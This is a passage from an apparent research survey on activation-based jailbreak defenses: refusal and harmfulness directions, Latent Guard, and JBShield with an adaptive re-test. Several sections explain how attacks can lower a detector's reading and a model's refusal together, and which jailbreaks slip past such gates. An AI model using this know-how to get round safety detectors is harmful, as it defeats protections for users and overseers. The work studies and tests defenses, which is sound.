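The vector $J^\top r$ is the refusal direction mapped back to the gate's layer. The earlier formula still applies, with $\rho$ replaced by the cosine between $c$ and $J^\top r$. Because the layers in between may amplify or shrink displacements, $b$ and $b+\alpha$ are also divided by the length of $J^\top r$.

A two-dimensional example shows how misleading the ordinary cosine can be. Take $c = (1, 0)$ at the early layer and $r = (0, 1)$ at the late one, which look orthogonal, and let the layers in between rotate activations:

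$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top r = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The carried-back direction has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with $c$, which is above the critical value of 0.75 for margins of 3 and 4. The attack therefore needs a displacement of length 4, not the 5 that orthogonal vectors would suggest. For example, the displacement $(-3.2, -2.4)$ has length 4, lowers the gate's reading by 3.2, and becomes $(0, -4)$ at the later layer, so both conditions hold. Intervening layers can also do the opposite and separate two vectors that look identical.

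$J$ maps an added vector forward, while its transpose maps a vector used for reading activations backward. Sadeghi and Becker make the same distinction when they transfer directions between models, using one map for steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map for detectors. The two rules agree for a pure rotation, but a real model's layers also stretch and compress, so the rules can give different directions.

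Researchers already compute carried-back directions for other purposes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian from each layer to the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts, to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. This correction was needed because an older technique, which assumes all layers share the same coordinates, gives uninterpretable results in early layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) writes the same operation as $J^\top u$, where $u$ is the vector that scores a word at the output.

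*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) took the gradient of the refusal direction with respect to early-layer activations, which amounts to computing $J^\top r$ for one prompt at a time. On a prompt about hugging, the most influential early feature represented sexual content. The refusal direction, carried back through enough layers, can therefore look like a detector for a harmful topic, which is also what a designer would want an early gate to read.

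*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) provides some direct evidence that later layers can make different directions more similar. The team trained models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. In Gemma 2 9B, they added 18 different concept vectors at layer 28. The resulting changes in activations had a cosine of about 0.2 with a shared direction at that layer, but about 0.75 by layer 41. A linear map with a constant offset, fitted on other concepts, predicted the later change with a cosine of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for rescaling the added vector. The shared direction is partly a product of the detection training, but a similar map fitted the original model nearly as well.

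Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction, then removed one from the activations and tracked the other on 128 harmful instructions. In later layers, removing either direction weakened the other, so orthogonality did not make them independent. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that two refusal directions 75 degrees apart are independent. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a persona direction could suppress nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals even though its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18.

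Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter test, "representational independence". Two directions pass if removing one doesn't change how strongly the activations align with the other at any layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately pass, so separation is possible. However, text optimized for the purpose could still greatly reduce the activations' alignment with one of them. Independence keeps a drop in one alignment from lowering the other, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from lowering both.

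The Jacobian also has limits. It changes from prompt to prompt, it describes the effects of only small displacements, and a matrix for one token leaves out effects that reach the refusal decision through other tokens. A Jacobian averaged over ordinary text may poorly describe the model's behavior on harmful requests near the gate's threshold, which matter most here.

### Why the cosine can mislead

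Even at a single layer, text can't move activations equally easily in every direction, and the cosine doesn't account for this. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under fairly mild assumptions that adding a steering vector almost always produces an activation that no prompt can reproduce exactly. This doesn't rule out attacks, because an attacker only needs some prompt for which both readings are low, not a particular activation.

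What matters in practice is whether the two readings tend to fall together when the input changes. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations over some set of inputs, the correlation between the readings is

$$\mathrm{corr}(c \cdot h,\; r \cdot h) = \frac{c^\top \Sigma\, r}{\sqrt{(c^\top \Sigma\, c)(r^\top \Sigma\, r)}}$$

This equals the cosine only in special cases, such as when activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose that they vary mostly along one diagonal, with

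$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The orthogonal vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then have readings with a correlation of 0.8. Conversely, $(1,0)$ and $(4,-5)/\sqrt{41}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but their readings are uncorrelated.

If we measure a displacement by how unusual it is for inputs of this kind instead of by its length, the same derivation gives the same formula, with the correlation in place of $\rho$ and each margin divided by the standard deviation of its reading. With margins of 3 and 4, a correlation of 0.8 is again above the critical 0.75. An attacker who can only move activations in the ways inputs normally do would gain as much from these two orthogonal vectors as from a single shared one.

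Published figures that adjust for covariance may measure something other than the correlation between the two readings. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a "whitened" cosine, which uses the inverse of $\Sigma$ where the correlation uses $\Sigma$ itself. The inverse is suited to comparing two displacements, not two readings. For the orthogonal vectors above, the whitened cosine is −0.8 while the correlation of the readings is +0.8, so a reader who mistook the cosine for the correlation would miss a serious problem.

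Uneven variation also affects what counts as a high cosine. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in four open models, activations at the token just before the answer effectively vary in only 8 to 15 dimensions, out of thousands. In three of the models, unrelated directions at that token could reach cosines of 0.41 to 0.51 by chance, compared with around 0.01 if all dimensions varied equally. A cosine of 0.4 between a condition vector and a refusal direction is therefore weak evidence that they represent related things, although the cost formula applies whatever the reason for the overlap.

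A more basic objection to relying on the cosine is that angles and lengths depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible change of coordinates to a small image classifier's activations and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosines between activations shifted by 0.13 on average. The readings, and therefore their correlation, don't change under such a transformation if one transforms the directions to match.

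A low cosine between two steering vectors doesn't prove that they do different things, as Cheng and colleagues found for refusal vectors. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) offer the explanation that many directions have no effect on later layers, so two vectors can differ a great deal in ways that don't affect the output.

The correlation between the two readings depends on the inputs. Any two readings that respond to harm will be correlated on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, but this is little evidence of how they behave under attack. A more informative measure is the correlation between the changes in the two readings when known jailbreaks are added to harmful requests. Even then, an adaptive attack may change activations in ways that none of the known jailbreaks do.

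### What a defender should measure

Neither the cosine nor the correlation is enough without the margins, because the critical value depends on their ratio.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Gate margin $a$ | the gate's reading on each harmful request, minus the gate's threshold | how far the reading must fall before the program stops steering |
| Refusal margin $b$ | how far one must lower the refusal reading before the unsteered model complies | what the model's own training contributes |
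| Cosine of $c$ and $r$ | the dot product of the two unit vectors, at one layer | a first check, valid only if the gate and the refusal decision share that layer |
| Carried-back cosine | the cosine of $c$ with the gradient of the later refusal reading, on harmful requests | the same check across layers |
| Correlation of readings | how the two readings change together between plain and jailbroken versions of a request | whether realistic inputs lower both |

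The margins vary between requests, so an average can hide the requests on which the defense is weakest. At a single layer, a defender can compute $\rho b$ for each harmful request and find the share for which it is at least $a$. Across layers, the carried-back cosine replaces $\rho$, and $b$ is divided by the length of $J^\top r$. This share estimates how many requests a jailbreak could get through by working against the model's own refusal alone, with no knowledge of the gate.

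## Do models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions?

In the open models studied so far, the harmfulness and refusal directions often differ, and in some layers they are nearly perpendicular. A harmfulness direction is therefore an attractive condition vector, since some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal readable. But the harm signal also helps to cause refusal, and other jailbreaks lower the readings along both directions.

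### Different signals at different tokens

In work that first appeared in 2024, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks also made unrelated classes less effective, which suggests that different jailbreaks may share a mechanism. They also investigated whether harmfulness features were involved, but it remained unclear whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

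Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied this question in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (NeurIPS 2025). Chat models receive the user's instruction followed by a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The team had noticed that refusal depends heavily on these template tokens, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

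At each position, the team located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had correctly refused and another of harmless requests that it had correctly accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests it had handled incorrectly.

| Mistake | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to accepted harmless requests |
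| Harmless request, refused | closer to accepted harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by whether the model will refuse. In tests that included neighboring tokens, only the instruction's last token showed the grouping by harmfulness in all three models, both for harmful requests the model accepted and for harmless ones it refused.

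Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that clustering alone can't settle the matter. A model might accept a harmful request because it misclassifies the request as harmless, in which case the later clusters would still reflect its assessment of harmfulness, even though that assessment is wrong. To rule this out, they designed a "reply inversion" test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model therefore had to use an agreeing word to identify harm, whereas refusal normally goes with a negative one.

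The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show that subtracting the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction each changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a harmful request should have made "Certainly" more likely.

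"No" is both a legitimate answer to the test question and a typical refusal word, so the result shows only that the refusal direction promotes a negative reply, which is not quite the same as declining to answer. The test still separates the harmfulness and refusal directions, because they have opposite effects on the same answer. Their cosine similarity was also low, at about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Yet adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made the models refuse them too, so its effect on refusal alone does not distinguish it from a refusal direction. Unlike a refusal direction, it also changes the model's assessment of the request.

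### Is the harmfulness direction really about harm?

Instructions end in different words or punctuation marks, so a direction measured at their last token may partly track which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of the last token explained the readings along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Some signal remained after a correction for this, since models trained on the same data still agreed with each other in a subset of the runs, with a correlation of 0.74. But a gate built at this position may respond to how a request ends as well as to what the user asks for.

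Matched prompts avoid much of this difficulty. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and averaged activations over the whole request instead of using one token. They then placed both requests in roleplay settings that cut refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, and measured how much of the original difference between harmful and benign requests remained, with 1 meaning all of it.

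In late layers of three models, when roleplay had turned a refusal into a non-refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained at the request itself, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. When the model still refused despite the roleplay, 0.26 to 0.30 remained at those later tokens. These results, from newer models and better-controlled prompts, fit the pattern Zhao and colleagues found.

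Even so, a gate at the request might not open. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a difference between two averages, and roleplay could lower the harmful and benign readings together without changing that difference. A gate with a fixed threshold tuned on plain requests might stay closed for both. A defender would have to check the readings themselves or tune the threshold on roleplay as well.

Zhao's team built both directions from much the same contrast at different tokens. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used different contrasts as well. In Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, they computed the harm direction by contrasting harmful and benign prompts, and the refusal direction by contrasting refused and answered prompts. The absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was at most 0.10 at every layer. *The Geometry of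 Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity in attacks spread over several messages, but its second direction separates successful attacks from failed ones and only partly reflects refusal.

Removing refusal also doesn't remove the harm signal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows that a single direction could separate harmful from harmless instructions in each of 12 models, including models with no safety training and models whose refusal had been deliberately removed.

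### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to flag unsafe content. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 17.8%.

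That is a large gain for a detector that needs no second model, but a quarter of the persuasion prompts still got past it, and persuasion was one of the areas where Latent Guard did particularly well. Zhao and colleagues describe its accuracy across the jailbreak methods tested as comparable to or better than Llama Guard's. It was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which a gate on the refusal direction would tend to misclassify.

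The team also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how the models represented harmfulness, so a detector of this kind can keep working after the model itself stops refusing.

Latent Guard detects harmful requests but doesn't act on them. A system that uses it must still decide how to handle a flagged request, for instance by cutting off the answer or adding a refusal vector. The results support using the model's representation of harmfulness to decide when to steer, but they don't test this detection together with a refusal vector.

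### Separate directions can still fall together

Chua and colleagues also measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions across all layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They used the two token positions from Zhao's work, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine peaks near layer 12 and is lowest in late layers, roughly 20 to 28. They found a similar structure in five model families.

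The interpretation that one vector represents harm and the other refusal is based on the clustering and reply inversion experiments. The cosine between the vectors doesn't show this on its own, since both come from the same prompts.

Chua and colleagues then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. The last two columns below are inferences about what simple gates would do if they opened on high readings at that layer. The team didn't test such gates.

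| Jailbreak | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | Gate on harmfulness | Gate on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | high | low | opens | stays closed |
| Rewording the request | low | high | stays closed | opens |
| Disguising the request as code | low | low | stays closed | stays closed |

A harmfulness gate would work better than a refusal gate against persona framing, because this jailbreak removes the model's refusal signal but leaves the harm signal in place. Rewording has the opposite effect, so replacing a refusal gate with a harmfulness gate would lose protection against it. A gate that opened when either signal was high would catch both, but it would also raise more false alarms.

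Disguising the request as code defeats all of these gates. The readings fell together even though the two directions are almost perpendicular at this layer, perhaps because the disguise hides the content from which the model computes both signals. (Chua and colleagues responded by training models to activate the two directions together, which is the opposite of separating them.)

There is also a causal reason to expect the readings to move together. If adding a harmfulness direction at some layer raises refusal, then, for small changes, subtracting it should lower refusal. In the previous section's terms, the harmfulness direction has a positive cosine with the refusal direction carried back to that layer, even if the harmfulness and refusal directions look perpendicular when compared directly. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so the two are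 still partly coupled in the models they studied.

Reblitz-Richardson found a more direct link between harm and refusal in OLMo-3 7B. He copied progressively larger parts of the model's moral representations between the requests in 42 matched pairs and measured how much of the refusal response transferred with them. Copying only the part along a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying more. About three quarters of what refusal responded to lay outside these moral representations, so harm was one of several inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusal responded to broader moral content.

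This suggests that a harmfulness gate would still open under an attack that acts only on the later refusal signal, because such an attack can leave the earlier representation of harm intact. But if an attack hides the harm early, it may close the gate and also remove one of the inputs to the refusal decision.

The cosine between Zhao's two directions can't measure the strength of this second effect, because the directions belong to activations at different tokens. Estimating that strength would require a gradient of the refusal reading that includes the path through attention from one token to the other.

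### Reading the harm signal works better than adding it

A defense that reads the harmfulness direction could also add that direction to the model's activations to produce a refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested both uses against a jailbreak that forces the model to begin its reply with agreement. The main experiments used four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

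In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the forced opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a linear probe on activations at the last token of the prompt to detect harmfulness. A linear probe is a classifier that computes its score from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Harmful requests that the model answered under attack scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.966 for refused harmful requests and 0.055 for benign ones.

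The reading doesn't change because the forced opening comes after the prompt, and a model computes each token's activation only from that token and earlier ones. The opening therefore can't affect any gate that reads only the prompt, including one on the refusal direction. The experiment supports checking the prompt, but it doesn't show that a harmfulness direction works better than a refusal direction against this attack.

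Adding the harm direction was much less effective. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B under attack, with the direction added at layer 12.

| What Kwon added, and where | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harm direction, reply tokens only | 48% | 12% |
| Random directions of equal length, reply tokens only | 14% | 3% |
| Harm direction, prompt and reply tokens | 58% | 40% |

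The 14% for random directions is an average over 24 directions, which individually ranged from 0% to 60%. The harm direction clearly did better than the average, but some of its effect may come from disturbing the model in general. When Kwon searched over layers and strengths, the best setting restored 83% of refusals, but the model again refused 40% of benign requests.

Much of the over-refusal is explained by which tokens the harm direction is added to. Adding it to the tokens of a benign prompt makes the model represent the prompt as harmful, which can be avoided by adding it only to the reply. A gate that applies steering only when it detects a harmful prompt would also reduce this over-refusal.

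Kompella and Mahajan had more success with Sarvam-30B. They added the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of generation, which restored refusal in 65% of the cases where the model had complied with a harmful request in an Indian language, compared with about 13% for a random direction of equal length. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse only 4% of benign requests. These results don't contradict Kwon's, because the requests involved no forced opening for the added vector to overcome.

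The refusal direction in Sarvam-30B, by contrast, describes how refused and answered requests differ, but it rarely produced refusals when Kompella and Mahajan added it. If a refusal direction is defined by its effect, the harm direction fits the term better in this model. Using the harm direction both to trigger the defense and to steer the model toward refusal would again create a shared-direction defense, even though that direction is perpendicular to the one labeled "refusal".

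### How far the harm reading generalizes

The scores from Kwon's probe depend heavily on how requests are worded. The probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from AdvBench, the standard collection used to train it, but 0.49 to unsafe requests from another collection. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would miss many of those requests even if nobody was trying to evade it. Training on harmful requests from a second source improved detection, but it also raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming from 12% to 64%.

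The probe did track more than alarming words. Kwon compared harmful and benign requests with and without such words, using 120 prompts of each kind:

| Requests | Refused by Qwen2.5 1.5B | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Benign, with alarming words | 59% | 0.225 |
| Benign, without them | 8% | 0.035 |

The model refused more than half of the benign requests with alarming words, yet their average harm score stayed low. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by refusal. A trained classifier can evidently still find information about harm there, which means the two positions are less cleanly divided than the clusters suggest.

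These results also led Kwon to withdraw an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim rested on a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction. Much of that apparent separation came from benign requests that the model refused because of their wording, so the refusal direction partly represented alarming language. When harm and wording were varied independently, harm was the main influence on refusal. A low cosine can therefore result from the choice of prompts as well as from a real separation in the model.

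### Detection and control in another task

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the directions for detecting a problem and acting on it, without using harmful requests. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of a country that doesn't exist. The model should decline to answer when the country is invented, but it usually makes up an answer.

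From layer 5 onwards, a classifier could perfectly separate the real from the invented. The team built two directions from the model's output weights, which score each possible next word. The detection direction contrasts cautious openings of an answer with confident ones, and the intervention direction contrasts refusing words with compliant ones. Their cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. When the detection direction was built from activations instead, its cosine with the intervention direction was −0.06.

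Across four models, the cosine between the two directions from the output weights was between 0.12 and 0.20. Yet Gemma 2 2B made up answers about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented thing. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine doesn't predict whether a model will act on what it detects, or how easy the model is to steer.

The team also tried a gate that projected the output of one layer's feed-forward part onto the detection direction and used the result to adjust attention in later layers. None of the nine versions they tested improved on the unmodified model. They explain this by the small difference between real and invented things in any one layer's output, which is only about 0.01, whereas the total accumulated over all layers is about 50.

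This is weak evidence against gates like CAST's, because they read the accumulated activation, where the difference is large, and add a vector instead of adjusting attention. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another measurement in the paper, in which each of the last several layers contributes a difference of about 5 to 7. But the failed gate shows that a signal can be easy to detect in the model as a whole and still be useless at the point where a designer reads it.

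Two directions can detect the same property well and still differ greatly. The detection directions from output weights and from activations both separated real from invented things almost perfectly, yet their cosine similarity was only 0.11. If harmfulness behaves similarly, a designer could choose, from many possible condition vectors, one that jailbreaks affect less.

### How many dimensions does refusal have?

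The coupled failure is less likely in a model whose refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, so it matters how concentrated refusal is.

Labunets measured this in a case study of OLMo 2 1B. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) takes the activation of each harmful prompt, subtracts the average harmless activation and stacks the results into a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

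where $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of $M$, from largest to smallest. The value is 1 if all the rows lie along one direction and grows as they spread more evenly over several. For 60 harmful prompts, it was only about 1 to 3.

The stable rank can be low even if more than one direction controls refusal. All the rows share the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and if that average is large, the stable rank will be close to 1 whatever smaller differences exist between prompts. Those smaller differences could still affect some refusals.

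Labunets traces the concentration to training data in which refusals begin with the same few words. If $f$ is the share of examples that begin with the most common first token, the matrix of target first tokens has a stable rank of exactly $1/f$. The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 4 if a quarter begin with the most common one. This repetition concentrates the training updates, and so the changes in the model's activations.

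To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing a single refusal direction reduced refusals less. The experiment used one small model and edited its activations directly, so it doesn't show that varied refusals also make jailbreak prompts less effective.

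Kwon tested this by predicting which requests the model would refuse. Under a weakened version of the forced opening, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Since every request was harmful and used the same attack, a direction that separated the two groups would reflect the model's decision more than the subject of the request. Kwon measured this separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is chance.

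The best single direction reached 0.73, while a probe using the whole activation reached about 0.85. The difference-of-means direction for this decision had a cosine of only 0.06 with the harm direction, but it predicted refusals no better than the harm direction did (0.65 against 0.64) and restored no refusals when Kwon added it under the full attack. These results suggest that the decision is spread over several directions, although 70 requests is a small sample for such an estimate. The gap between the best single direction and the full probe recurred in other Qwen models but not in SmolLM2 1.7B, where one direction did as well as the full probe.

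Kwon's result is compatible with Labunets's, and with the earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing one direction can disable refusal, because a direction may be necessary for refusal without containing all the information needed to predict it. The coupled failure depends on whether the direction is necessary.

Models also decline for reasons other than harm. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built separate directions in Qwen3 4B for declining ambiguous questions, questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and harmful requests. The most effective directions had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 with each other, but they came from different layers, which makes the exact values hard to interpret. Steering experiments confirmed some overlap. Steering with the direction for harm or for missing knowledge also affected the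 other two kinds of declining, while steering with the direction for ambiguity did not affect refusals of harmful requests.

The overlap can have side effects. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm-based direction, the model named an invented actor for a fictional film character it had previously said it didn't recognize. A defense that adds such a direction could instead make the model decline questions that are merely vague or unfamiliar.

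## What happened when a defense that reads and adds the same vector was tested?

JBShield is a defense that reads a vector to detect jailbreaks and adds the same vector to restore refusals. Its developers found that it stopped nearly all the jailbreaks they tried. A second team then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, and about half of their prompts got past the detector and drew a harmful answer. Part of this looks like the coupled failure, but part comes from a separate feature of JBShield, which acts only when two different scores are both high.

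### How JBShield works

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, treat a jailbreak prompt as a harmful request plus something that persuades the model to comply, and they extract one vector for each part. For the toxic vector, they randomly pair 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones. For each pair, they subtract the harmless prompt's last-token activation from the harmful prompt's at one layer. These differences form the rows of a matrix $D$. The toxic vector $v_t$ is the first right singular vector of $D$, which is the direction that maximizes the sum of the rows' squared projections.

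The jailbreak vector $v_j$ comes from the same procedure, but with pairs of jailbreak prompts and plain harmful prompts. It has its own layer, and each type of jailbreak gets its own vector.

The toxic vector is probably close to a refusal direction of the kind that Arditi and colleagues extracted. If $m$ is the average of the $N$ rows and $C$ is their covariance, then

$$D^\top D = N\,(m m^\top + C)$$

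and $v_t$ is the leading eigenvector of this matrix. When $m$ is long compared with the spread of the rows, $v_t$ points almost exactly along $m$, which is the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. Neither team reports the angle between the toxic vector and a refusal direction. Zhang and colleagues did check which words the toxic vector promotes at the model's output. In Llama 2 7B these include "Sorry" and "cannot", while in Llama 3 8B they include "Illegal" and "legality", so the vector looks more like refusal in one model and more like harm in the other.

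To check a new prompt, JBShield computes two cosines:

$$s_t = \cos(h - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h' - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j)$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the last token's activations at the two layers. JBShield flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so JBShield does not flag it and relies on the model to refuse.

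For a flagged prompt, the steering component changes the activations at the same two layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \delta_t v_t, \qquad h' \leftarrow h' - \delta_j v_j$$

The strength $\delta_t$ is the average projection of harmful prompts onto $v_t$ minus that of harmless prompts. If a jailbreak lowered an activation's projection to the harmless average, the push would bring it back to the harmful average.

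JBShield therefore reads both vectors, then adds the toxic vector and subtracts the jailbreak vector. Only the toxic vector can produce the coupled failure, because an attacker who lowers the activation along it removes what the defense would have added. Lowering the activation along the jailbreak vector makes the same change the defense would have made, so it should weaken the jailbreak itself.

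### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested nine jailbreaks on five open models and found that JBShield cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

| Model | No defense | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0% |

The zeros are rounded: in each of those three models, one of the nine jailbreaks still succeeded on 2% of its prompts. MMLU scores changed by less than 2% because steering rarely runs on ordinary inputs.

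Both steering steps reduced attack success. Average attack success rose to 12% when the team skipped adding the toxic vector, and to 13% when they skipped subtracting the jailbreak vector. Adding the toxic vector mattered more in Llama 3 8B, where attack success averaged over the nine jailbreaks was about 6% without that step and 3% without the subtraction.

Zhang and colleagues generated new prompts against the defended model for five of the nine jailbreaks and reused existing prompts for the other four, according to their artifact appendix. They also ran three adaptive attacks designed to get around JBShield. None succeeded on Llama 3 8B, and the highest success rate on any model was 18%.

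The detector did less well when Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) independently tested it, in *Hiding in Plain Text*, on prompts that reframe a harmful request but keep its goal. Its accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.75 on eight models, compared with an average of 0.95 in the original tests. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.75, close to the 0.77 that Zhang and colleagues had reported for a similar jailbreak on that model, but for Vicuna 13B it was 0.63, compared with 0.98. Farzam and colleagues were proposing a rival detector, but they didn't design their prompts to evade JBShield, so the drop reflects how well JBShield generalizes, not its resistance to an informed attacker.

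### The adaptive re-test

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar attacked JBShield on Llama 3 8B, mostly with 100 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the defense. Zhang and colleagues hadn't released an implementation of the original adaptive attacks or described them in enough detail to repeat, so Derya and Sunar designed their own.

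The table shows the results of four attacks, each aimed at lowering different quantities. An attack succeeds if the detector doesn't flag the prompt and the model gives a harmful answer. Percentages are out of the prompts that the attack managed to produce, not the 100 requests.

| What the attack lowered | Prompts produced | Toxic score above threshold | Jailbreak score above threshold | Success against the detector |
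|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal reading only | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Jailbreak score only | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxic score only | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Refusal reading and toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% |

A classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. Zhang and colleagues had used the same classifier, and it had matched all of their own labels on a small sample from this attack family on Llama 3 8B.

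### Lowering refusal left the detector working

Derya and Sunar ran five versions of the attack that targeted only the model's own refusal. In all five, the toxic score stayed above its threshold on at least 92% of prompts, and the success rate was at most about 6%. An attacker who knew only about the model's refusal would therefore have gained little. In this model, the toxic vector and the refusal direction were separate enough that the detector still worked under an attack on refusal.

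This doesn't show that the two directions are far apart, because the toxic score can stay high even when the activation has moved a long way. Let $x$ be the projection of $h - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$ onto $v_t$, and let $n$ be the length of the part perpendicular to $v_t$. The score is then

$$s_t = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + n^2}}$$

With $n = 3$, halving $x$ from 9 to 4.5 lowers the score only from 0.95 to 0.83. The score depends on the activation's direction from the harmless average, and much less on its distance. An attack could remove enough of $x$ to stop the model from refusing and still leave the score above the threshold.

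Another possible explanation is that the toxic vector and the refusal direction come from different layers. Derya and Sunar also don't report how many of these prompts would have drawn harmful answers with the detector switched off. The attack produced a prompt for nearly every request, which they take as a sign that it had suppressed refusal.

### Lowering the toxic score often removed refusal too

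The attack that targeted only the detector's toxic score is the closest published evidence for the coupled failure. Half of the prompts it produced also got a harmful answer from the model.

The attack on the jailbreak score, which worked through the jailbreak vector, also closed the gate on every prompt. But none of its 100 prompts got a harmful answer, so the model's own refusal was still intact. Closing the gate through the toxic vector, by contrast, often removed refusal as well.

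The attack on the jailbreak score changed the input much less than the attack on the toxic score did, because a plain harmful request already has a fairly low jailbreak score and the attack finished within a few steps. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the amount of change instead of its direction. A fair control would alter the prompt just as much without aiming at the toxic vector, but Derya and Sunar didn't run one.

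A second doubt arises because an attack can lower the toxic score by increasing $n$ as well as by reducing $x$. If $x$ stays at 9 and $n$ grows from 3 to 16, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.49 although the activation's projection onto the toxic vector $v_t$ has not changed. Derya and Sunar report the scores for this attack but not the projections, so it is unclear how far the activation fell along $v_t$.

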